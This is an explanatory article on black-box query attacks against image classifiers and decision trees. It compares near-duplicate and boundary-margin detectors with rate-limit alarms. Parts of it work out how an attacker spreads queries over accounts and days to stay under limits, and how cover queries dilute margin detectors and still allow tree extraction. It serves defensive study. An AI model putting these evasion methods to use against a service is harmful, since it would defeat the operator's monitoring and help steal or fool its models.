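# Detecting clusters of near-duplicate queries at a classifier's decision boundary, and how this differs from volume alarms

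## Why does an attacker crowd the decision boundary with similar queries?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a file or an email, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Companies use classifiers to filter spam, moderate images and recognise faces, and they often keep the program on their own servers: customers send an input over the network and get an answer back. An attacker with no more access than a customer can still do damage by sending one input after another and using each answer to choose the next, until the classifier makes a useful mistake or the answers are enough to build a copy of it. Such an attempt is a query attack. (Researchers on digital watermarks, who met the problem first with detectors that answer only yes or no, call it an oracle attack.)

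A query attack tends to leave a cluster of near-duplicate queries in the service's records. These queries differ from one another far less than ordinary users' queries do, and many of them sit close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. A defender can search for such clusters, or can ignore what the queries contain and raise an alarm when their number in some period passes a limit. The two methods catch different attackers and wrongly flag different innocent users, partly because an attacker learns so little from one answer.

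### What the attacker is looking for

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, is 32 pixels square and has three colours, so it has 3,072 numbers. An image from the larger ImageNet collection, at 224 pixels square, has 150,528. Each image is therefore a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and any two images have a distance between them. A neural network classifier gives each point a probability for every class and outputs the most probable class. The decision boundary is the set of points where that output changes from one class to another, and where the two leading classes have equal probabilities.

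A query attack usually aims to find an adversarial example. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) defines this as an input that lies within a small distance ε of a natural one but that the network classifies differently. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered so slightly that people still see a dog, but the classifier doesn't. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In both cases, a line from the natural picture to the altered one crosses the decision boundary, so the attacker must find a crossing very near the natural picture.

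An attacker who had the network's internal weights could calculate which way to change an input. A remote attacker has only the classifier's answers, which may be hard labels that give only the class or soft labels that give a probability for each class. Attacks that use soft labels typically need fewer queries and succeed more often (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*). The service can always look at the probabilities, even when it returns only the class.

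### Ten halvings on a line

Suppose an attacker has one picture that the classifier labels "cat" and another that it labels "bird", and can blend them in any proportion. The cat is at position 0, the bird is at position 1, and the label changes at 0.3, which the attacker doesn't know. To find this point in the fewest queries, the attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats this with that half.

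| Query | Position | Answer | Distance from previous query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | bird | – |
| 2 | 0.2500 | cat | 0.2500 |
| 3 | 0.3750 | bird | 0.1250 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | bird | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | cat | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.2969 | cat | 0.0156 |
| 7 | 0.3047 | bird | 0.0078 |
| 8 | 0.3008 | bird | 0.0039 |
| 9 | 0.2988 | cat | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.2998 | cat | 0.0010 |

After ten answers the attacker knows that the boundary lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. Each answer halves the interval, so ten of them shrink it to 1/1,024 of the starting distance. The gaps between queries shrink at the same rate, so the last five queries span less than a hundredth of the line. A person shown those five blends would think they were the same picture.

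An attacker crowds the decision boundary to learn more from each query. An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only when the attacker thinks both values are equally likely. Late in the search, a query at 0.9 would certainly return "bird" and teach the attacker nothing. The attacker learns only from queries whose answers are uncertain, and these lie closer to the boundary as the search goes on. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a theoretical paper on attacks against language models, gives the general rule that the minimum number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks.

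An attacker could locate the boundary just as precisely without reacting to any answers, by sending 1,023 evenly spaced blends in an order fixed beforehand. Only a few of those would lie near the boundary, but the attacker would need about a hundred times as many queries.

Ordinary inputs mostly stay away from the decision boundary. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) note that training rewards a network for giving the right class a probability near 1, so most genuine pictures get a confident answer. At the boundary two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above one half. Zimmer and colleagues used this difference to build a defence that applies random noise, or another light transformation, to an input only when the classifier's confidence is low. Against one strong hard-label attack, it raised the share of images still classified correctly by up to 9 percentage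 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, while lowering accuracy on ordinary images by at most 2 points. This is indirect evidence that the attacker's queries fall near the boundary, since a defence confined to low-confidence inputs could hardly hinder a search that avoided them.

### Why thousands of dimensions call for repeated small probes

Ten queries can find the boundary along the line between a cat picture and a bird picture, but that crossing is rarely useful, because a cat blended with 30% of a bird looks wrong to anyone. The attacker wants a crossing much closer to the cat. For CIFAR-10 pictures, the boundary is a surface with 3,071 dimensions, and moving along nearly all of them doesn't help. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why successive queries in this search are similar. Each round takes only a small step from the current best attempt,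 and an attacker who sees only labels must also sample points around that attempt to learn which way the boundary runs there.

With soft labels, an attacker can change a picture slightly and compare the probabilities before and after to see whether the change helped. This works at any distance from the decision boundary. With hard labels, the same small change usually makes no difference to the answer, because the label flips only if the picture was already close enough to the boundary for the change to carry it across. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that hard-label attacks therefore have to keep their search in a narrow region around the boundary.

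Even at the boundary, one label shows only which side an altered copy landed on, so the attacker needs many copies to estimate the boundary's local slope, meaning the direction that leads straight across it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) showed in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that if the attacker makes many small random changes around a boundary point and counts each as positive or negative according to the label it produces, their average points roughly along the slope. This works because the random changes spread evenly over both sides. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) describes how their components along the boundary cancel out while the component across it remains.

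The changes also have to be small, because a curved boundary looks flat only from close up. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright show that the error in the average direction vanishes as the changes shrink. The error grows with the number of dimensions, so images with more pixels need smaller changes. The estimate is also valid only at the boundary, so after every move the search must find the boundary again with another run of shrinking steps.

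How poor the estimates are can be worked out. Xu and colleagues consider *q* random probes at right angles to one another in a space of *d* dimensions, and compare the estimated direction with the true one by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. The expected square of that cosine is

(2(*q* − 1)/π + 1) / *d*.

For a CIFAR-10 picture, one probe gives 1/3,072, a hundred give about 0.02, and a thousand give about 0.21. It takes about 2,400 to reach one half. For ImageNet pictures at the 299-pixel size that Xu and colleagues used, *d* is 268,203, and a thousand probes give only about 0.002. In practice, attackers do not wait for an accurate slope. A direction slightly better than chance still brings the picture a little nearer, and the attacker repeats the process from the new position. Some methods also search fewer dimensions or use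 information from the attacker's own model. The formula still explains the large number of nearly identical pictures, because each label provides very little information and the useful labels all come from the same small neighbourhood.

The attacker's goal also makes the queries similar, because the final altered picture must stay within a permitted distance ε of the original. Two pictures within ε of the same original are within 2ε of each other. Any attack that keeps its trial pictures within ε, as many soft-label attacks do from the start, therefore produces a cluster no wider than 2ε, whatever its search method.

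### Three traces that need not come together

By its later steps, the halving search leaves three patterns in a service's records: the queries are close to one another, they are close to the boundary, and each depends on the answers to earlier queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) discusses detectors built on each of these patterns. Defenders benefit from distinguishing the three, because innocent traffic can show any one of them alone.

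Queries are often similar without being near the boundary or depending on earlier answers. A fixed security camera that uploads a still every few seconds sends near-duplicates all day. If the scene plainly shows a car park, the classifier's confidence stays high and no picture is near the boundary. The camera also sends each still regardless of how the classifier labeled the last one. Lee and colleagues tested their detector on similar camera stills and on copies of one picture with random noise added.

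Queries can fall near the boundary without being similar to each other, simply because the inputs are hard to classify. A wildlife group might upload a season's worth of blurred night photographs, each of a different animal in a different place. For many of them, the two highest probabilities would be nearly equal, which is the usual sign that an input is near the boundary. This is only a proxy for distance, because how far a photograph must change before its label flips also depends on how steeply the probabilities vary around it. The photographs would have little in common, and the group would have settled their order before seeing any of the classifier's answers.

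Curious users, like attackers, may choose each query based on earlier answers. Someone trying out a plant-identification service might submit a photo of a rose, see that the answer is right, and move on to a fern and then a cactus. These pictures are unlike one another, and the classifier labels each one with high confidence. A defender has to examine the sequence to find this dependence on earlier answers, because no single request reveals it.

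Not all attacks leave every one of these traces. A soft-label attack may start from a picture that the classifier labels confidently and work outwards, so its early queries are similar and dependent but far from the boundary. An attack prepared entirely on the attacker's own model sends no trial queries, so it leaves none of the traces.

### How much closer attack queries are

Of the three, similarity is supported by the clearest measurement. In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight query attacks on an ImageNet classifier, six with hard labels and two with soft, and calculated the average distance between consecutive queries. Depending on the attack, it was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between ordinary images, which they estimated from 2,000 random pairs.

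The gap is large, but random pairs make an easy comparison. Two random ImageNet pictures rarely show the same kind of object, let alone the same scene, whereas a real service also receives video frames, bursts of holiday photos and repeated uploads. False alarms come from the closest innocent pairs, and an average over random pairs contains almost no information about them. The comparison may also understate how close attack queries get, because Li and colleagues averaged only over consecutive queries. The nearest pair anywhere in an attack's record may be closer still, and a detector that keeps a history can look for it.

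Li and colleagues also argue that this kind of search "inevitably" produces some highly similar queries. Their measurements support this for the attacks they ran, but the theory doesn't establish it for every possible attack. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove lower limits on the number of yes-or-no queries an attacker needs, even with unlimited computing power. The limit rises as the decision boundary becomes less predictable, and for one simple kind of neural network on an artificial task it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Their attacker must find changes that work across much of the data, which is harder than fooling the classifier on one picture. The limits also apply only to the number of queries, not to how similar they are. It is well documented that known attacks send similar queries, which helps them use fewer queries overall,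 but an attacker willing to send more might be able to avoid the similarity.

### How many queries an attack takes now

Hard-label attacks have come to need far fewer queries. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for the robustness of image classifiers, puts the first hard-label attack at around a million queries for one image. Later methods brought that down to tens of thousands and then to thousands, and by 2021 two methods needed fewer than a thousand on ImageNet.

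*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods for targeted attacks with hard labels, the most demanding combination. In the main results, a run counted as a success only if it reached its goal within 5,000 queries. Successful runs averaged between 1,628 and 2,917 queries on CIFAR-10, depending on the method, and between 1,169 and 2,249 on ImageNet. These averages exclude the many failed runs. In the main comparison on ImageNet, the best method succeeded for 40% of the pictures, and one method never succeeded. The test let each ImageNet pixel change nearly seven times as much as each CIFAR-10 pixel, so the lower ImageNet averages do not mean that larger pictures are easier to attack.

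Soft labels reduce the count to hundreds of queries. Javeri and colleagues ran six attack variants against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with a cap of 1,000 queries. Successful runs averaged 112 to 546 queries, and success rates ranged from 80% to 99%. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, two of the attacks averaged 134 and 252 queries. These attacks were untargeted, which is an easier task and explains part of the difference from the hard-label figures. When Yuan and colleagues tested hard-label methods on untargeted attacks, the two best each fooled the classifier on about two thirds of ImageNet pictures within 1,000 queries.

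Some attacks run much longer. Lee and colleagues say label-only attacks can need up to tens of thousands of similar queries, and Xu and colleagues let targeted attacks on ImageNet pictures continue to 20,000. With one of Xu and colleagues' own methods, the average distance between the altered picture and the original was still falling at the end, from 9.94 to 7.38 over the last 5,000 queries. The size of the cluster therefore depends a good deal on how faint the change has to be. An attacker who can accept a more visible change stops sooner and leaves fewer near-duplicates for a defender to find.

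## What does a volume alarm count, and how does a slow attacker stay below it?

A volume alarm fires when the number of requests, or of flagged requests, passes a limit within some period, whatever the requests contain. It is the obvious defence against an attack that needs hundreds or thousands of queries. Most network services already use such rules for other reasons, limiting how many requests each customer can make in a given period and refusing the rest or alerting an engineer.

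### Windows, buckets and quotas

The simplest volume alarm uses a fixed window. The service divides time into equal stretches, such as calendar days, and counts each account's requests, resetting the count to zero at the start of each stretch. The makers of Apache APISIX, an open-source program that screens requests on their way to a service, warn that a client can double the intended rate by bunching requests around the reset. Under a limit of 100 a day, for example, someone could send 100 pictures just before midnight and 100 just after. A sliding window prevents this by always counting back from the present, so the limit holds for any 24 hours. It takes more memory, because the service has to keep or estimate the times of recent requests.

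A token bucket leaves more room for short bursts. Each account has a store of tokens that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Every request uses one token, and an account with none left has to wait. If the bucket holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* a day, the account can send at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* days. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the customer documentation for the Claude language models, describes this kind of bucket.

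Some limits cover much longer periods. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes quotas from rate limits. A quota caps usage over a long period, such as a month, and usually depends on what the customer pays. A rate limit protects the system from overuse, and NIST recommends setting it per user and over a short period, such as one or five minutes.

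A service can also count only failed or rejected requests. NIST recommends locking an account after repeated failed logins, and an image-moderation service could likewise lock an account whose uploads its filter keeps rejecting.

These forms differ mainly in how they handle bursts. Over a long period, each limits an account to an average of *r* requests per day. A token bucket allows up to *b* + *rt* requests in *t* days, but the initial store *b* soon becomes small relative to *rt*. A patient attacker sends no bursts, so *r* is the only part of the limit that constrains them.

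### What a count leaves out

Suppose two accounts each send 90 pictures in one day. One belongs to a family sorting its holiday photographs, and the other to an attacker sending blends of the same cat and the same bird. The counter reads 90 for both. It does not record that the attacker's pictures are nearly identical, lie close to the decision boundary and depend on the classifier's earlier answers.

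Some services also measure the size of requests. OpenAI, for example, limits the number of requests, images and tokens (the short pieces into which a language model divides text). But size does not indicate whether one image resembles another.

A volume alarm therefore treats any two streams of requests alike if the accounts, times and sizes match. A limit low enough to catch an attacker who sends 50 queries a day will also catch every innocent account that sends 50 or more. The share of innocent accounts it catches is the alarm's false positive rate, and the defender can lower that rate only by raising the limit, which lets the attacker send more queries a day.

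### Dividing the attack by accounts and days

A single attack would be too small to notice in a count of a service's total traffic. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation, and an attack of 1,205 queries would be 0.0004% of that. NIST also advises against relying on limits for total load, because they do little good and let one user crowd out the others. Useful limits apply to each account, so the number of accounts also matters.

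Suppose an attack needs *Q* queries and the attacker spreads them over *m* accounts, each sending *r* a day. The time it takes, in days, is

*T* = *Q* / (*m r*).

The classifier gives the same answer whichever account asks, so the attacker can pool the answers and lose nothing by the division.

The hard-label attack HopSkipJumpAttack provides an example value for *Q*. When Li and colleagues ran it on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, it succeeded every time and needed 1,205 queries on average. The table shows how many days that many queries would take, rounded up to whole days. NIST's example limits are 100 requests a day for free accounts and 10,000 for paying ones.

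| Limit per account per day | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 121 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 402 | 41 | 5 |

At 100 requests a day per account, an attacker finishes in 13 days with one account and on the second day with ten. To make the attack take a year with one account, the service would have to set the limit at about 3 requests a day, which an ordinary user could exceed by uploading four photographs. Even then, an attacker with ten accounts would need only 41 days. Stretching that to a year would require limiting each account to one request every three days.

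Larger pictures give the defender more time. On ImageNet the same attack averaged 12,402 queries, so one account limited to 100 a day would need 125 days. Ten such accounts would need 13 days, which almost exactly cancels the advantage of the larger picture.

The attacker also chooses the method, and some methods need far fewer queries than others. The eight attacks that Li and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 averaged between 1,009 and 67,126 queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day, one account would need almost two years for the slowest of them but only 11 days for the fastest. The soft-label attacks that Javeri and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 would take only two to six days under the same limit. Making the shortest of these take a year would again require a limit of about one request every three days. A limit that is strict enough for one generation of attacks can therefore be too loose for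 the next.

How large *m* can be depends on what the service treats as a separate customer. Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits for a whole organisation, so registering new organisations would raise an attacker's total, but adding users to an existing one wouldn't. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who controls many accounts and network addresses, and they cite measurements showing that attackers often do. Spreading queries over accounts also weakens similarity detectors that examine each account separately, and waiting can also defeat detectors that discard old queries.

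Counting flagged requests tightens the limit if the attack triggers flags. Suppose a moderation filter labels pictures "allowed" or "prohibited", and the service locks any account with more than 10 prohibited uploads in a day. A search that straddles the boundary gets each label about half the time; the ten halvings between the cat and the bird gave five of each. The attacker can therefore send only about 20 queries a day from each account, so 1,205 queries take about 61 days with one account or 7 with ten. In general, if a fraction *f* of the queries raises a flag and each account is allowed *F* flags a day, *Q* queries from *m* accounts take *Qf* / (*mF*) days.

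Ordinary customers rarely upload prohibited pictures, so the service can keep *F* low without troubling many of them. But if the attacker is moving a picture from "cat" to "bird", neither answer is prohibited, so the count stays at zero. The alarm also treats ten rejected versions of one picture the same as ten unrelated rejected pictures.

### Limits in current use

Most published limits are far too high to slow an attack of 1,205 queries. One of NIST's examples allows each user 83 requests per five minutes, or 23,904 a day. At that rate, an attacker would finish in the fifteenth five-minute window, a little over an hour after starting. Another NIST example is a quota of 500,000 calls a month, and the attack would use about 0.24% of it.

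NIST's preference for short windows makes sense for its purpose. A customer whose traffic exceeds a five-minute limit sees a few failures and recovers, whereas one who exceeds a 24-hour limit may lose the service for the rest of the day. Short windows also smooth the load on the servers. But a short window doesn't measure what an account does over a month.

Commercial limits are higher still. In December 2026 the lowest of Anthropic's three standard tiers allowed 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, though new organisations may start below that. These limits apply to language models rather than picture classifiers, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but even at 1,000 requests a minute, 1,205 requests would take little more than a minute. The same tier caps spending at $500 a month, which would stop an attack of 1,205 queries within the month only if each query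 cost more than 41 cents.

Both companies also limit how quickly traffic may grow. Anthropic lets an organisation's use of a model rise each minute by a fixed amount above its recent peak. OpenAI can return a "slow_down" error to a customer whose traffic has risen too fast, even if the customer is within every other limit. It suggests that customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. These rules detect sudden surges, so they would not flag an account that sends a steady 100 queries a day.

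OpenAI recommends that companies building products on its models set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. This is better suited to slow attacks, because a weekly or monthly count can reveal steady use that no five-minute window would show. A reviewer can also read what the user sent, which the count doesn't include. An attacker can again respond by keeping each account below the limit and using more accounts.

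ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European telecommunications standard, requires developers who open a model to outside customers to apply controls against attacks made through that access. Its example is a limit on the access rate to make the model harder to reverse-engineer. Developers choose the limit themselves, and the arithmetic above suggests that few could set one low enough to stop a slow attacker without other controls. The standard also requires operators to log what users do and recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches. A search for clusters would need such a log, and the log would have to include the queries or some summary of them.

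### What counting does well

Volume alarms take very little computation and memory. According to *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a guide to building them with the Redis database, a fixed window needs one counter per user per window. The counter is a single number, far smaller than any stored picture, and the service can delete it when the window closes. The service doesn't have to inspect or store customers' photographs to run the alarm, which matters a good deal if they are medical scans or identity documents. The rule is also easy to explain to a customer who has triggered it.

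Volume alarms are the right tool when the volume itself does the damage. MITRE's *Excessive Queries*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an attacker who sends large numbers of ordinary requests to overwhelm a service or run up its bills. The requests need not resemble one another, so a detector that looks for clusters could miss the attack. Google Cloud's *Rate limiting overview* likewise presents its limits as a way to stop a few clients from exhausting an application's resources. In a query attack, by contrast, the number of requests is only a by-product of the attacker's search.

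A limit still makes it harder to carry out a query attack quickly. Rearranging the formula gives *mT* = *Q*/*r*, so the limit determines how many account-days the attack needs, and the attacker chooses how to divide them between accounts and days. At 100 queries a day per account, the CIFAR-10 attack needs about 12 account-days, so an attacker who wants the result today needs 13 accounts. At 10 queries a day, the same attacker needs 121. If each account requires a new phone number or payment card, that may put off an attacker with little money or a close deadline. Altering a thousand pictures, each needing its own search, would take 12,050 account-days even at the limit of 100. An attacker who spreads the queries over more days risks the service replacing its classifier in the meantime and moving the boundary.

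### Delaying the answers

Watermarking researchers proposed another way to use time. A watermark is a faint signal hidden in a picture, film or recording, and an integrity watermark lets a program called a detector check whether anyone has altered the file. *Counteracting Oracle attacks* (Venturini, 2004) proposes adding a time constraint to the detector. *Oracle Attacks and Covert Channels* (Venturini, 2005) treats the detector's answers as a covert channel, an unintended route by which information escapes, and proposes restricting it through randomness, delay, or both. *Oracle Channels* (2008) makes the same three proposals.

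If a yes-or-no detector handles one request at a time and answers once a minute, it leaks at most one bit a minute, and 1,205 queries take about 20 hours. Stretching them over a year would require a delay of more than seven hours before each answer, which is equivalent to the limit of about three queries a day.

A delay on each answer and a daily query limit affect an attacker differently when the service accepts new requests while earlier answers are still pending. Under a delay, the attacker waits once per round of queries, however many the round contains. Random probes around a boundary point don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send a hundred in one round. In a halving search, each query depends on the last answer, so with a delay of one hour, ten halvings take ten hours. An attacker who sends ten queries at once can cut the interval into eleven parts, and three such rounds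 narrow it to 1/1,331 of its length, slightly better than ten halvings. For steps that must follow one another, extra accounts therefore help less against a delay than against a daily limit. Sending ten queries at a time makes this part of the attack only about three times faster, whereas under a daily limit ten accounts make the whole attack ten times faster.

Delays also make innocent users wait. An hour's delay would ruin a plant-identification service, but a short one would be acceptable for some detectors. *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2017) gives the DVD copyright system as an example of a watermark detector that users can query without seeing inside it. If a player checked each disc once, before the film began, few viewers would mind a ten-second pause. For an attacker with one player, the pause would stretch 1,205 queries to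 more than three hours, and the defence would not rely on counting queries per account.

Randomness is weaker by itself. Tondi and colleagues note that an attacker can average out a randomised boundary. If the detector independently gives the wrong answer to each query near the boundary one time in five, an attacker who repeats a query five times and takes the majority answer will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Repeating every query raises *Q* from 1,205 to 6,025, which takes about 100 hours instead of 20 at one answer a minute. Randomness and delay therefore multiply each other's effect, but honest users whose files fall near the boundary also get a wrong answer one time in five.

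## How can a service measure crowding at the boundary?

Watermark detectors make this measurement easy because they already calculate how close each file is to the decision boundary. In a common design, the detector multiplies each number in the file by the matching number in a secret watermark and adds up the products. This total, called the correlation, is high if the file contains the watermark, and the detector reports a watermark when the correlation passes a threshold. The user sees only the result, but the operator can also record the gap between the correlation and the threshold.

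In *Are you threatening me?*, Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2014) proposed catching oracle attacks with a second detector, or metadetector, that examines the queries reaching the first. It was an early example of a margin detector, which keeps a record of past queries and fires when too large a share of them falls in a narrow band around the decision boundary. Tondi and colleagues explain that its only assumption about attackers is that they must send a number of queries close to the boundary to succeed. Once the detector fires, the operator can ban the user or switch to a more complicated boundary.

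The test decides between two explanations for the last *N* queries: honest users sent them, or an attacker did. The operator first caps the false positive rate, which here is the share of honest batches that set off the alarm, and then looks for the rule that catches the most attacks within that cap. A simple version counts the queries in the band. If each honest query independently has a probability *p*₀ of falling there, the chance that *k* or more of them do is

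Σ C(*N*, *j*) *p*₀^*j* (1 − *p*₀)^(*N* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *N*,

where C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* queries out of *N*. The operator sets the alarm at the smallest *k* that keeps this sum below the cap.

Barni and colleagues report that a few queries are enough to reveal an attack, and the model of honest files that Tondi and colleagues use helps to explain why. In that model, the correlations of unmarked files form a bell curve around zero, and those of marked files form an equally wide curve around a higher value. Suppose the watermark is strong enough to put the two centres ten standard deviations apart, with the threshold halfway between them. About 3 in 100,000 honest files then land within one standard deviation of the threshold. The chance that two or more of 100 honest files do so is about 5 in a million, so the alarm can safely fire at the second query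 in this band. An attacker who runs a halving search between a typical marked file and a typical unmarked one enters the band by the fourth query and stays there, which sets off the alarm by the fifth.

### Honest and hostile queries in the same batch

The 2014 analysis assumed that every query in a batch came from the same kind of user. In practice, a service receives honest and hostile queries together, and an attacker can add ordinary-looking "cover queries" to dilute the attack. *The Effectiveness of the Meta-Detection for Countering Oracle Attacks in Watermarking* (Tondi, Comesana-Alfaro and colleagues, 2015) dropped this assumption and derived conditions under which the test still works well.

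Hostile queries are harder to detect when they are a small fraction of traffic. Suppose a fraction *a* of queries is hostile, and that honest and hostile queries fall in the band with probabilities *p*₀ and *p*₁. The expected share of queries in the band is then *p*₀ + *a*(*p*₁ − *p*₀), compared with *p*₀ for honest traffic alone. Over a record of *N* queries, the expected excess in the band grows in proportion to *N*, while the chance variation in honest traffic grows only with the square root of *N*. A longer record therefore makes the excess easier to detect, but if the attacker's share halves, the record must be four times as long.

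Suppose 5% of honest queries and 80% of hostile ones fall in the band, and the operator wants the excess to reach four standard deviations of honest variation. If 10% of the traffic is hostile, this takes about 135 queries, including 14 from the attacker. At 1%, it takes about 13,500, including 135 from the attacker. At 0.1%, it takes about 1.35 million, including about 1,350 from the attacker. HopSkipJumpAttack needed 1,205 queries on average for a CIFAR-10 image, so the attacker would usually finish before the excess reached four standard deviations.

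As with a volume alarm, the operator therefore has to test each account separately. An attacker must then send their own cover queries to dilute the near-duplicates, and each cover query counts towards any request limit.

### A margin around each leaf of a decision tree

In *Forgotten Siblings*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) applied the idea to machine learning, using decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on its features, such as whether a flower's petals are longer than a certain length. Each path ends in a leaf, which assigns a class to a box-shaped region of possible inputs. The edges of these boxes are easy to calculate.

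The attack they wanted to stop copies a decision tree rather than causing it to misclassify inputs. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that this attack worked on BigML, a commercial prediction service that returned a confidence score with each class. An attacker could use the scores to tell the tree's leaves apart, then find the edges of each leaf by binary search, one feature at a time.

Quiring and colleagues put a margin inside the edges of every leaf, with a width that depends on how the training data are distributed there. For each leaf, the defence calculates the ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside it. It averages these ratios over all the leaves and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.3. In a tree with ten leaves, the average would reach 0.3 if three leaves had as many queries inside the margin as outside and the other seven had none inside.

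They tested this on five small public datasets, using half of each to build the tree and set the margins. The table shows the average results over five repetitions when the service blocked the attacker at the first alarm.

| Dataset | Leaves in tree | Queries to copy whole tree, no defence | Queries before block | Leaves copied before block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% |
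| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% |

On the College data, an attacker who could have copied the whole tree in 2,216 queries had only a tenth of the leaves when the service blocked them. Sending the queries more slowly would not have helped as long as the service kept its record, because the ratio doesn't depend on time. Quiring and colleagues also tried returning random classes after the alarm instead of blocking. The halving searches then kept finding false edges, and the attacker learned nothing more in a million queries.

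There is less evidence about honest users. Quiring and colleagues simulated them with the held-back half of each dataset, and the average ratio at the end of each honest sequence was never above 0.2. Even if the 25 sequences (five datasets, five repetitions each) had come from unrelated customers, seeing no false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 11% of sequences. The held-back records also came from the same source as the training data, whereas a real customer's may not. The 0.2 figure describes only completed sequences, so the ratio could have been higher early on, when a few queries can shift the average a lot.

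### What cover queries did to the tree defence

Quiring and colleagues next let the attacker send 40 cover queries for every useful one, choosing random values within each feature's range. The attacker didn't know where the edges were, so some cover queries fell inside margins and some leaves received too few. Repeating one safe query would not have worked either, since it would have lowered the ratio in only one leaf. To bring the ratio in every leaf down to 1/40, far below the alarm threshold, the attacker would have had to place every cover query outside the margins and spread them across the leaves in proportion to the attack queries.

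They also tested better-informed attackers who had part of the training data and used it as cover. The table shows the share of leaves copied with 40 cover queries per useful query.

| Dataset | No training data | 10% known | 20% known | 50% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100% | 76% | 91% | 100% |
| Carseats | 46% | 50% | 87% | 100% |
| College | 8% | 29% | 64% | 100% |
| Orange Juice | 48% | 46% | 92% | 100% |
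| Wine Quality | 11% | 43% | 91% | 100% |

The paper's summary is more favourable than these figures. According to the summary, "the whole tree can still not be extracted" with random cover queries, and the attacker recovers only half the leaves. But the attacker copied the whole Iris tree in 4,412 queries, almost exactly the original 108 queries with 40 covers each, which suggests that the alarm never fired. The claim about half the leaves fits the results for Carseats and Orange Juice. On College and Wine Quality, the covers didn't help, and the attacker was blocked after slightly fewer useful queries than before.

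Quiring and colleagues emphasise that an informed attacker who knew 10% of the training data could not copy a whole tree. With 20%, the attacker recovered at least 87% of the leaves on four of the five datasets, which for most purposes is a successful theft. With 50%, the attacker stole every tree, but could probably have trained a decent copy from that much data without using the service. The number of covers also made a large difference. With one cover per useful query, no attacker recovered more than 30% of the leaves, however much data they had. With five covers and half the data, attackers recovered at least 89% of the leaves on every dataset except College, where they recovered 32%.

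Cover queries make the attack more visible to a volume alarm. At 100 requests a day, copying the Iris tree takes two days without covers and 45 days with them. If a service runs both alarms, the attacker must accept either a high ratio or a high count, although spreading the queries over more accounts would lower the count on each.

### The top two probabilities of a neural network

Margins are harder to draw for inputs with many dimensions. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, a 2020 paper on protecting models from theft, reports that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues found in *PRADA* (2018) that the watermark-style defence was ineffective, prone to false alarms and unsuitable for such inputs.

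As the number of dimensions grows, more of a box's volume lies near its boundary. If the margin takes up 5% of the width at each end of every dimension, the part outside the margin is 0.9^*d* of the volume in *d* dimensions. That is 66% for 4 dimensions, 17% for 17, and practically nothing for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. This affects decision trees less because a leaf has edges only in the features tested on its path.

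A neural network's decision boundary has no closed form, as *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) points out, so the operator has no formula for a picture's distance from it. An approximate test treats a query as close to the boundary if the network gives the two most probable classes nearly equal probabilities, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and flags an account that sends many such queries. Lee and colleagues call this boundary detection and credit it to Xiu-Chuan Li and colleagues' *Decision-based adversarial attack with frequency mixup* (2022), which also introduced an attack for evading similarity detectors.

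The gap between the two probabilities is only a proxy for distance, which near the boundary is roughly

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / *s*,

where *s* is the rate at which the gap closes in the steepest direction. A picture with a gap of 0.20 and a rate of 2 is about 0.1 units from the boundary. One with a gap of only 0.02 but a rate of 0.05 is about 0.4 units away, so the simple test would rank the two pictures in the wrong order. Calculating *s* would correct this, but it means extra computation for every query.

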